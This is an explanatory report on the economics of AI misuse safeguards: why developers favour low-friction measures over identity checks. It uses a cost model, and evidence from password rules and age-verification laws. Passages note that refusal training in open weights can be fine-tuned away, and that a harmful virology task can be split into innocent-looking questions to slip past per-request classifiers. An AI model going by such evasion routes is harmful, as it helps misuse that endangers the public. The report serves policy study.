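# Why AI developers favour safeguards that users do not notice, and what those safeguards leave uncovered

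## Which safeguards users notice and which they do not

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of those abilities would also help a person break into a network or work towards a biological weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using a model to cause harm. Many safeguards operate without most customers knowing. Others require a passport, an application form or a wait of several days, and a customer who dislikes that can go to a competitor. However, much of the harm from a missing safeguard falls on people who never used the product.

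An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples, called its training data, how to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that largely determine how it responds. After an expensive first round of training on a huge body of text, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on new data to give it particular skills or habits. Most leading developers then offer the model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on computers they control and letting customers send requests over the internet. Some instead publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and fine-tune it again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers cannot recall these open-weight models.

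### The same question from two people

In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw in one of its components. Suppose an engineer and a thief each ask a model, in the same words, to write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The engineer wants to confirm that her repair to a company's website holds, while the thief is looking for sites that have not been repaired. This request is dual-use, meaning that the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and so is much of computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone patching a system or from someone attacking it.

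Developers could also use data filtering, which removes material on dangerous subjects from the training data. A model that had learned nothing about exploits would not help a thief, but it would also be less useful to engineers and probably to many ordinary programmers, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses coding as its example of a capability that is highly valuable to legitimate users and also open to misuse. Filtering looks better suited to a subject like virology, where most customers would not miss the removed material.

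Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. The model can judge a request only from the conversation. The engineer can explain that she has permission to test the site, but the thief can type the same sentence, so Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, regards context supplied by the user as untrustworthy. When the two requests are identical, the model must either help the thief (an under-refusal) or turn away the engineer (an over-refusal), and better training on the text of requests cannot change this.

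Classifiers, separate automated systems that read requests or answers and block or flag some of them, have the same limit. Anthropic trained the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to sort security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Writing exploits falls into the second, "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic describes as part of the everyday work of security professionals. It still expected to block these requests, from professionals and attackers alike, until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew were acting in good faith.

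Two other measures depend on how an account is used over time. With background monitoring, the developer examines records of use for signs of abuse. If the thief later asks for help with stolen passwords, for instance, the developer may notice and close his account, though he may already have his exploit. A rate limit caps how much any one account can ask for. A single question will not reach the cap, but the limit would slow the thief if he set the model to probing thousands of websites. It would equally slow an engineer with a very large body of code to check.

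The remaining option is to find out who is asking. Safeguards that do this are called access controls. They decide who may use a model or capability, and how much, instead of judging only the content of a request. A rate limit tied to an account is a crude example. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity, and sometimes their purpose, before or during service. Legitimate customers lose a few minutes and some privacy, while malicious ones have to give their real name, use someone else's or go elsewhere. Because proof of identity doesn't reveal a customer's intentions, Wybitul expects basic identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators. Gated access is stricter and limits a model or capability to users the developer has approved, often after asking about their employer and planned work.

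OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the effect with the React flaw itself. Asked for an exploit, the standard GPT-5.5 flagged or declined the request and suggested alternatives such as a scanner for affected versions. The version for vetted defenders wrote and documented the exploit, but would not use it to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger verification, built the attack and tried it on a test service. OpenAI chose these exchanges as illustrations, so they don't show how often each version decides correctly, but they do show that the same request can get opposite answers depending on what the developer knows about the user.

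### Where each safeguard acts

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides protections against misuse into those in the model, which include safety training, and those in the surrounding system, which include monitoring and access restrictions. This division largely explains the last column of the table below.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Information it uses | Who bears the cost | Does it survive publication of the weights? |
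|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before and during training | The documents in the training data | The developer, for sorting the data; users who need the missing knowledge | Largely, though later training can add knowledge |
| Refusal training | Taught in fine-tuning; takes effect at each request | The request and the conversation so far | The developer, for training; users with legitimate requests that the model declines | Only until someone fine-tunes it away |
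| Classifiers | At each request or answer | The text going in and coming out | The developer, for extra computing; users whom they block by mistake | No |
| Background monitoring | During and after use | Records of conversations and accounts | The developer, for storage and reviewers; all users, in privacy | No |
| Rate limits | Once use reaches a cap | The volume of use per account | Heavy users; the developer, in lost sales | No |
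| Identity checks | Before or during service | Identity documents, sometimes a selfie or business details | Users who must verify; the developer, in fees and lost customers | No |
| Gated access | Before use of a model or capability | Identity, employer, purpose, security arrangements | Applicants and those turned away; the developer, for reviews and lost sales | No |

Classifiers, logs and account checks run on the developer's computers, so they do not protect a downloaded copy of the weights. The copy keeps the effects of refusal training, but it also keeps the knowledge the model was trained not to share, and fine-tuning can make the model share it. Data filtering resists fine-tuning better because the model has less harmful knowledge to share. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning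 than defences added after training, although it may also leave the model without some useful abilities.

Rate limits are the hardest safeguard to classify because developers cap usage for reasons unrelated to misuse. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, subscribers on one paid plan could use up to half their weekly allowance on the Mythos 5.1 and Fable models combined. That rule appears among the subscription terms, with no mention of attackers. Such a cap may still slow an attacker, but it is weak evidence that a developer was willing to inconvenience users for the sake of safety.

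### Friction as a matter of degree

Friction is the time, money, effort, privacy or function that a legitimate user loses because of a safeguard. A low-friction safeguard is one that most legitimate users never notice. No safeguard in the table is always high-friction or always low-friction. Someone who asks for recipes and holiday plans won't notice refusal training until the model declines a reasonable question. Someone holding a passport up to a camera will notice an identity check, but if the developer asks only one user in a hundred to do this, the other ninety-nine may never learn that the check exists. If the check takes ten minutes, the average across all users is six seconds each.

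A low average trigger rate can hide large differences between users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, automated checks ran on every request, but Anthropic said its safeguards were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions, so most customers would rarely have noticed them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56 per cent when testers counted refusals as failures. The benchmark is not a sample of real traffic, and an unusually large share of its questions concern subjects that the classifiers monitor. The result still indicates that refusals fell heavily on people whose work involves those subjects.

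Developers can adjust this friction. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, reasoning that a wide "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. It acknowledged that users would have reasonable requests refused, and Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it was working to improve the safeguards after launch. Anthropic later redrew the boundary for biology so that far fewer benign requests would trigger the classifier. It also passed many blocked requests to a less capable model, so that users still got an answer, if perhaps a worse one, and it chose to make that switch visible. A silent switch would have caused the same loss of function, but fewer people would have noticed.

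How much effort identity checks take varies just as widely. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a physical government photo ID and may also require a live selfie, but only in "a few use cases". OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also describes such requests as occasional. Approval for sensitive work takes more effort. For example, individuals who want OpenAI's trusted access for security research need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. Few customers will ever apply, so even a demanding procedure can leave the typical customer unaffected.

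Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens, however innocent, would add friction to at most 0.85 per cent of queries. He bases this upper bound on published data about how people use Claude. For comparison, he cites a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5 per cent for an existing classifier system. The share of users who would meet the check at some point is likely to be larger than the share of queries. Even so, the estimate suggests that access controls need not be much more noticeable than existing filters if developers limit them to narrow subjects.

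### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Whether legitimate users notice a safeguard is a separate question from whether it judges the content of a request or the person making it. Safeguards that judge content often go unnoticed, as refusal training does, while those that judge people are often visible, as an application form is. But the wide safety margin on Fable 5 judged only content and was obvious to the scientists it affected. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often set off the safety monitors, which would judge people by their record without a well-behaved customer ever encountering the restriction. Data filtering judges neither requests nor users, because it is applied to documents before either exists.

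How noticeable a safeguard is affects how many customers the developer loses, but the misuse it can catch depends on what it checks. Wybitul gives the example of a person who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. A model will probably refuse to explain this outright, so the person breaks the task into ordinary questions, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Each question alone could come from a student. A safeguard that checks only the content of one request at a time is therefore unlikely to stop any of them, even if it is good at recognising openly harmful ones.

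Judging the person does not always add friction either. Wybitul notes that if a developer demands verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse, a legitimate user gains an option and loses nothing. The engineer with the React exploit is roughly in this position, since an identity check is better for her than a flat refusal. Friction rises when the developer requires a check for answers that everyone could previously get without one. The developer would also have to take this step to guard against the person with the string of innocent-looking virology questions.

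The claim to be tested is that developers adopt low-friction safeguards before others and apply them to more users and models. The evidence could support one part of the claim without the other. OpenAI's arrangements in February 2026 appear to fit both parts. Refusal training and automated monitors covered the general service, while the identity-based scheme was a pilot for people doing higher-risk security work. Anthropic's launch that June fits less well. The public received Fable 5 with conspicuous classifiers, and at the same time a small group of approved defenders received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Gated access therefore reached far fewer people, but it did not come later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the successor models followed the same pattern in September, with Fable 5.1 on general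 release and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. The claim is about what private incentives favour, so an identity check that a government requires would do little to refute it.

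## How the costs fall on the developer

A simple model can show why a profit-seeking developer might install one safeguard and reject another that would prevent just as much harm. The model and its round figures are invented for this report as an illustration.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer adopts a safeguard whenever

sH > F + n(k + dm)

On the left, H is the harm, in dollars, that the safeguard prevents in a year, and s is the share of that harm that the developer would have borne through lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation. On the right, F is the fixed cost of the safeguard, n is the number of users it checks and k is the cost of each check. A share d of these users leave because of the check, and m is the profit margin that the developer earns from one user in a year, so dm is the average margin lost per user checked.

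Suppose the harm H is $100 million and the developer bears a share s of 10 per cent, so preventing the harm is worth $10 million to the developer. A data filter that no user notices, with a fixed cost of $5 million, is then worth buying. Now suppose an identity check on all 10 million users would prevent the same harm. Each check costs $2 and the requirement drives away 5 per cent of users, each of whom would have brought in $60 a year. The cost per user is $2 plus 5 per cent of $60, or $5, for a total of $50 million. The developer rejects the check, although it would prevent twice as much harm as it costs. The developer would break even only if it bore 50 per cent of the harm.

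The developer could instead check the 1 per cent of users whose activity looks riskiest. This costs $0.5 million and pays for itself if it prevents more than $5 million of harm. It is a better purchase than the filter only if it prevents more than $55 million. The table uses an assumed figure of $80 million.

| Safeguard | Harm prevented | Benefit to the developer | Cost to the developer | Decision |
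|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | Adopt |
| Identity check on all users | $100 million | $10 million | $50 million | Reject |
| Identity check on 1% of users | $80 million | $8 million | $0.5 million | Adopt |

A developer can combine safeguards, but each new one reduces harm only by catching what the others miss. If the filter has already stopped $90 million of the harm, the small check can prevent at most the remaining $10 million. It is still worth buying if it prevents more than half of that.

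### Fixed costs and costs per user

Filtering the training data costs about the same whether ten thousand people or ten million use the finished model. The $5 million filter costs 50 cents per user with 10 million users and 5 cents with 100 million, while the identity check costs $5 per user at any size. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, growth makes the filter more attractive but not the check. The developer's benefit in the example is $1 per user, so checking everyone would be worthwhile to the developer only if it cost less than $1 per user, including the cost of lost customers.

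Real prices are close to the $2 in the example. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of established verification services at under $2 per user. The payments company Stripe, in *The easiest way to verify identities*, lists $1.50 for checking an identity document against a selfie. It also looks up identity numbers for 50 cents, but only US social security numbers. The lookup would pass the $1 test if few users quit, but a thief could type in a stolen number.

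These sums become large for a mass-market product. Most of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay no subscription, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Checking all 900 million at Stripe's list price would cost $1.35 billion. That is almost 7 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which passed $20 billion according to Knobloch's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. OpenAI would be a large enough customer that it could presumably negotiate a discount.

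The same figures suggest that no single value of m fits all users. OpenAI's revenue is roughly $22 per weekly user, before costs and including sales to businesses, but a subscriber is worth far more than that and many free users far less. The fee for the check may exceed everything the developer would earn from a free user, while the larger worry with subscribers is that they will leave. The conclusion in the example would hold with a margin of $20 instead of $60, because the check on everyone would still cost $30 million.

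The developer pays the verification fee once per user but loses the margin on departed customers every year. In the example, it would spend $20 million on fees in the first year and relatively little afterwards, while the $30 million in lost margin would recur.

Safeguards that judge content can also have costs per user. Suppose the $5 million safeguard were a set of classifiers that wrongly blocked enough requests to drive away 1 per cent of users. The developer would lose another $6 million in margin, and at a total cost of $11 million it would reject the classifiers as well. The developer therefore has an incentive to prefer safeguards that few legitimate users notice, whether those safeguards inspect requests or people.

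### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. In the example, $90 million of the prevented harm is external to the developer and does not enter its decision. The developer will reject the check on everyone if it would prevent less than $500 million of harm, even when the harm prevented exceeds the check's $50 million cost. The gap between those two thresholds widens as s falls.

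Nobody can observe s directly, and 10 per cent is an assumption. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Its example is a system used to make intimate images of someone without consent, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victim. Victims can sue, but it is unclear how well existing law fits a product for which developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

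Research on computer security has studied a similar decision for longer. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information. Each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before, so the firm stops when another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss. They proved that, for two broad families of curves linking spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss expected without the spending. In one of their examples, the expected loss is $400,000 and the firm does best to spend $100,000. That halves the probability of a breach and leaves an expected loss of $200,000, because reducing it further would cost more than it saved.

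This calculation counts only the firm's own loss, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they do not deal with externalities. If the $400,000 in their example were instead the loss to everyone, and the firm bore a tenth of it, the first dollar spent on security would save the firm only 40 cents, so it would spend nothing. It would start to spend only if its share rose above a quarter.

The 37 per cent ceiling does not apply directly to AI safeguards. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security and faces no new fixed costs. A fixed cost would raise the proportion that the firm spends or, if it were large enough, deter it from spending anything. They also exclude catastrophic losses, which are one reason to worry about AI misuse.

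There is some evidence that firms ignore outsiders in this way. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed senior executives and found that they gave externalities little or no weight when deciding how much to spend on security. The same project examined major breaches at four companies, including the retailer Target and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Companies raised their security spending soon after a breach, but the long-term financial damage was usually not significant. If that holds for AI developers, even the losses they bear themselves may be smaller than the headlines suggest.

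AI developers may differ from retailers and banks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited. A developer that cares about outsiders for their own sake will act as though s were higher, and how much higher probably depends on the competition it faces.

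### Customers lost to competitors

Of the $50 million that the full check costs, $30 million is lost margin from the 500,000 users who leave. If they all move to an equally good competitor, that competitor gains roughly what the first developer loses. The developer rightly counts this as a cost, but for society most of it is a transfer from one company to another. Society loses only where the departing users settle for a worse product, give up on AI or spend time switching.

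Malicious users can switch as well. A check by one developer may turn away thousands of them and still prevent little harm if a competitor serves them the same day. Competition can therefore weaken the case for a check by raising d and lowering H.

Both effects shrink if every competitor adds the same check, because people gain less by leaving. If d falls to 1 per cent, the people who would rather do without the product, the check costs $26 million. If nobody left, it would cost $20 million and the break-even value of s would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. The developer in the example bears only 10 per cent of the harm, so it would still lose money in the first year. But the fees are mostly a one-time expense, so the check would pay for itself after about two years, whereas with competition it loses money every year.

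In reality d would not fall to zero, because some people cannot pass a check however willing they are. In *Before going live*, Stripe warns businesses that some users will decline biometric technology, present an unsupported document or fall outside its coverage, and recommends giving them another way to verify. Anthropic does not accept student cards, digital driver's licences or temporary paper documents. If every developer applied such rules, the people they shut out would have no other developer to turn to, and society would suffer a loss that no competitor's gain would offset.

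### Safety spending in a supply chain

Many developers sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products on them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a market with one such provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which can damage the agency's reputation. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. Each firm can then add its own safety training before the firms compete for customers.

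In the main version of the model, the firms bear all the cost of accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest, because the firms will pay more for a safer AI model. But bargaining gives the provider only part of the extra value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry's combined profits. The firms generally invest more than that level, because each gains partly at its rivals' expense.

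The provider's shortfall can be large. Suppose it captures half of the gain through a subscription fee, and 10,000 of its general-purpose training examples protect a firm as well as 100 of the firm's own. Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will then collect only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profits, as long as the firms also do some safety training themselves. Tsoy's formula for the cost of accidents has the same form as one that Gordon and Loeb used for the risk of a breach, with training examples in place of security spending.

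Tsoy's result supports the view that a developer underinvests when others receive the benefit. In this case, however, the others are paying customers, so the developer can recover part of the benefit through its prices. It has no such arrangement with the victims of a cyberattack. In the cost model above, s should include some of the harm to business customers, because they will pay less for a model that causes them problems.

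The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and friction for users, both of which are central to misuse. It covers frequent, lower-impact errors and assumes that additional safety investment never makes the model less useful, so it cannot show whether a developer would prefer a filter to an identity check. This assumption may also explain why competition lowers the access fee but leaves safety investment unchanged in Tsoy's extension to several providers, where switching is costly. Safety training of this kind improves the product for the firms that pay for it, whereas an identity check makes the product worse for most of the people who go through it, and a competitor can win customers by not having one.

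### Other reasons to prefer unnoticed safeguards

Developers might favour these safeguards because they prevent more harm per dollar. In the worked example, each dollar spent on the check on 1 per cent of users prevents $160 of harm, compared with $20 for the filter and $2 for the check on everyone. A planner who cared only about the public would start with the same two safeguards as the profit-seeking developer, so the order in which a developer adopts safeguards is weak evidence about its motives.

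The planner and the developer may disagree about checking everyone, depending on how much harm the cheaper safeguards leave. If those safeguards have already stopped $80 million of the harm, the full check costs $50 million and can prevent at most $20 million, so both should reject it. If they have stopped only $20 million, the planner might want the check and the developer would not. The remaining harm is probably largest where harmful and legitimate requests look the same, as with the engineer and the thief who ask for the same exploit. Wybitul thinks the trade-off already favours verification in pathogen biology, but expects that in many other subjects developers may reasonably keep things as they are.

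Identity checks also have costs that don't appear in a developer's accounts. Anthropic says that its check typically takes under five minutes. If the 9.5 million users who stay in the example each spend five minutes on it and value their time at $20 an hour, the time they lose is worth almost $16 million. Adding the fees, and counting all the lost margin as a real loss, brings the total to $66 million, which is still less than the $100 million of harm. But if those users also valued the privacy they gave up at more than about $3.60 each, the check would do more harm than good.

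Such a valuation is quite plausible. Anthropic may ask for a template of the user's facial geometry as well as the photo ID and selfie, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the change raised concerns about biometric data. Wybitul warns that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

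Some people may also lose access altogether. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. The interview study *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) describes barriers that blind and low-vision people face when government services verify their identity, and a camera-based check could well create similar ones.

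These are good reasons for a developer to be cautious about identity checks, but they may not be its main reasons. A developer that wants to protect privacy and one that wants to keep its customers will often act alike, because users who object to handing over a passport are likely to leave. Background monitoring helps tell the two motives apart, because it exposes everyone's conversations to examination but few users notice it. A developer concerned mainly with privacy should hesitate over monitoring too, while one concerned mainly with losing customers has little reason to. OpenAI and Anthropic both run automated monitoring on their general services, which is some evidence that privacy is not the main reason for their caution about identity checks. The comparison is imperfect, because the developer already handles the conversations, whereas face and passport scans are new information that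 could do more damage if leaked.

Anthropic's identity checks on suspicious accounts are consistent with every explanation for why developers favour safeguards that users do not notice. According to SC Media, a spokesperson said the checks apply to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, and give those users a way to appeal. Checking so few people costs little, the people checked are more likely than average to be dangerous, and everyone else keeps their privacy. The company may also keep customers it would otherwise have suspended.

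Better evidence would come from a case in which all the main competitors added the same check at once, perhaps because a government required it. The fee and the loss of privacy per user would stay about the same, but customers would have less reason to leave. If developers then extended the check further than the rule required, competition had probably been discouraging them from doing so before. This evidence would still be imperfect, because the check would also prevent more harm once malicious users could not switch to a competitor without it, and that could be why developers extended it.

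Researchers could also compare products that carry similar risks but differ in how much each customer is worth and how easily customers can leave. If developers choose safeguards for the protection they offer, these differences should have little effect on the choice. If developers are worried about losing revenue, they should check fewer people where customers are worth more and can leave more easily. The most direct evidence would be a developer's own estimates, made before the decision, of how much misuse a check would stop and how many customers it would drive away. If a developer expected a check to prevent more harm than it would cause everyone, including through lost privacy, and still rejected it to protect sales, neither rival explanation would account for the choice.

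## What friction has cost in practice

The cost model above assumed that 5 per cent of users would leave rather than go through an identity check. No AI developer has published a measured figure, so the nearest evidence comes from other online services that have asked people to choose a stronger password, prove their age or confirm a payment. Their losses vary widely with what the service asks for and how easily people can go elsewhere.

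### Password rules

In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) asked why some websites require complicated passwords while others accept simple ones. They collected the rules of 75 sites, including the busiest commercial sites, banks, universities and government agencies, and opened accounts where they could to confirm them. They scored each rule by the weakest password it would accept, using the formula N log₂ C, where N is the minimum length and C is the size of the smallest character set the rule allows. A rule that accepts six digits scores 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits, which corresponds to a million possible passwords, and each further bit doubles that number.

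The largest, richest and most heavily attacked sites did not have the strictest password rules, as they would have if strictness followed risk. Facebook, with 400 million users, and the brokerage Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion, both accepted six-digit passwords. Criminals set up more than 32,000 fake sites in 2009 to steal PayPal passwords, yet PayPal's rule scored only 26.6 bits, compared with 47.6 bits for the US tax authority, which faced about a ninth as many fake sites.

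A better predictor was whether people could choose another provider when they opened the account. The median score was 19.9 bits where they could and 41.5 bits where they could not, which corresponds to about three million times as many possible passwords. Sites that carried advertising, and so earned money from each visit, also had much weaker rules than sites without it. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the strict sites were no more exposed to attack, but could annoy their users without losing them.

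Many of the commercial sites locked an account after a few wrong guesses and looked for fraud in the background, so competition did not necessarily make them unsafe. If three wrong guesses lock an account for a day, an attacker gets about 110,000 guesses in a century, and would still probably miss a randomly chosen six-digit number. Florêncio and Herley therefore thought that the universities and government agencies had caused a lot of inconvenience for very little security. They inferred this from how Amazon, PayPal and Fidelity managed with simple passwords, because nobody had good data on how many accounts attackers broke into by guessing.

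As with AI, companies that had to compete for users relied on safeguards that users rarely noticed. The parallel is weaker when it comes to telling legitimate users from attackers. An account lockout works because someone guessing a password behaves differently from its owner, whereas an engineer and a thief who want the same exploit may send identical requests. An AI developer that avoids a safeguard because users would notice it may therefore have no unnoticed one to use instead.

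*A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild* (Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer, 2017) repeated the study with 70 of the original sites and 67 German ones. Sites whose users could go elsewhere still had weaker password rules than the others, with median strengths of 26.6 bits against 47.6 in the United States and 26.2 against 31.0 in Germany. Advertising predicted weaker rules only in the American sample. The American sites had become stricter overall since 2010, but those with a reported password leak were not significantly more likely to have tightened their rules.

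German banks had some of the weakest password rules, with a median of 16.6 bits, but their customers needed a second proof, such as a one-time code, to authorise a transfer. This kept logging in easy and added friction only where money could leave the account. An AI developer might similarly ask for identification only before it provides help with exploits.

None of this proves that competition caused the weaker rules. Government agencies and universities may have followed the same official guidelines, as Florêncio and Herley acknowledge. A later survey, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, found that top-ranked sites had stronger rules than lower-ranked ones, which is in tension with the 2010 finding that the busiest sites were among the laxest. It also found that 12 per cent of sites accepted single-character passwords, often because of the default settings in the software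 they were built with, so some lax rules evidently reflect no decision about customers.

The finding about user choice has nevertheless held up in two countries, six years apart. If it also applies to AI, developers will probably impose the most friction where customers have no close substitute, such as on a model with a capability no competitor offers, and the least on everyday chatbots.

### How much effort users will spend

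Users also decide whether a safeguard is worth their time. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally. Suppose an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow wastes more time than the attack, even if it prevents every case.

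Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted company to steal passwords. He estimated direct losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, that equals less than three minutes of a person's time each year. Because banks usually reimbursed victims, users could gain nothing from guarding against phishing.

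These estimates are rough and do not measure how many people leave a service, but they suggest that AI users will have little patience with identity checks. Showing a passport to an AI developer mostly protects strangers, unlike choosing a strong password, which protects the user's own account. In return, the user mainly gets access to the product, and a competitor may offer a similar one without the check.

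Herley's argument is less useful for deciding whether society should want the check. He compares costs with the average harm and sets the worst case aside because very few users experience it. With dangerous pathogens, the worst case is the main reason for having a safeguard, so a low average harm in past years would not be very reassuring.

Herley also points to the cost of customer support, which the model above left out. If 10 per cent of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million, not far short of his estimate for phishing losses in the whole country. Identity checks also create support work when a scan fails, a document has expired or a suspended customer appeals, so the $2 fee in the worked example is probably too low an estimate of what each check costs.

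How much effort people will accept may also depend on what they have already been asked to do. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort, the benefit to themselves and what they thought the company gained. The researchers proposed that managers treat employees' willingness to comply as a budget that can run out. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that a perceived conflict between security and productive work was one reason employees broke the rules.

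Interviews like these can show how people reason, but not how big the budget is. The idea may also not apply to customers. Few employees would leave a job over a password rule, so those who run out of patience tend to find a way round it, whereas an AI company's customers can also cancel. If the idea does apply to them, their tolerance for a check depends on what they have already put up with. A scientist whose harmless questions have been refused all week may be much quicker to leave when asked for a passport than someone who signed up that morning.

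### Age checks and the sites that skip them

The best evidence on users who leave comes from pornography sites. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring such sites to verify that visitors were adults, and many other US states followed. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data from states without such a law to estimate how searches would have developed in the states that had one if they had not passed it. It treated the difference between actual searches and this estimate after the law took effect as the law's effect.

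Over three months, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that obeyed the age-verification laws, fell by 51 per cent, while searches for XVideos, a Czech site that ignored them, rose by 48.1 per cent. Searches for VPNs, which can make users appear to be elsewhere, rose by 23.6 per cent. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and most of the 3,200 alternative versions of the analysis found changes in the same direction. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the published version, gives the same figures.

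Although the first two percentages are similar, the increase in searches for XVideos offset only about a third of the fall for Pornhub, which had started with about three times as many searches. The remaining users may have gone to smaller sites, used a VPN, typed an address directly or given up. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, or between adults and the children the laws were meant to keep out.

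Pornhub responded to most of the later laws by blocking the whole state, so the 51 per cent also doesn't isolate the effect of an age check. Louisiana gives a clearer picture, because Pornhub stayed there and used a state-backed system that disclosed only whether a visitor was an adult. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the 34-point average across all the states studied, while searches for XVideos rose by about 24. A fairly private check appears to have reduced searches for Pornhub about as much as blocking did, although this rests on a single state, and people may go on searching for a site that has blocked them.

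Visitors to a free pornography site have unusually strong reasons to stay anonymous and little to lose by leaving. Many have no account there, and they can find a near-identical site with one search. A person who occasionally asks a free chatbot for a recipe also has little to lose by leaving, though less reason to stay anonymous. A programmer who pays for a subscription and has built a working routine around one model would lose much more. The American figures are therefore probably a better guide to casual users of AI than to subscribers.

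It also mattered that many sites ignored the laws. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please* found low compliance in its study of three states, two of which required age checks. Britain's Online Safety Act brought in age checks in July 2025. There, by contrast, all ten of the most popular pornography sites now have them, as do most of the top 100, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance following publication* (2026).

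British visits to pornography sites fell by a third in the months after age checks began, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom in MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). Pornhub claimed that its own British visitors fell by 77 per cent. The BBC could not verify that claim, but its *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reported that Google searches for the site had dropped by almost half. If both visitor figures are roughly right, other sites gained many of the people Pornhub lost, or at least kept more of their own.

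The British figures support the idea that each company loses fewer customers when its competitors have to add the same check, but they also suggest that the loss remains substantial. A third is probably too high an estimate of the share of people who gave up, because someone using a VPN no longer counts as a British visitor. Many people did complete the checks. Ofcom counted more than 69 million age checks across 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, though one person could account for several. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* describes its results as early findings.

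### What people do when asked for an ID

*Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how many people refuse a particular kind of check, which search data cannot show. The researchers recruited 1,635 American adults for what appeared to be a study of romantic films with adult content, and told them that they had to prove their age first. Each person then saw one of seven checks, chosen at random and presented as the一product of a fictitious company called AgeGuardian. The software only simulated uploads of documents and faces, and the researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

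| Check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Tick a box | 99% |
| Age estimated from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimated from the face by AI | 51% |
| Government ID, with a promise to limit use of the data and delete it | 27% |
| Government ID, with a promise to limit use of the data | 24% |
| Government ID, no promise | 23% |
| Government ID and a liveness check | 18% |

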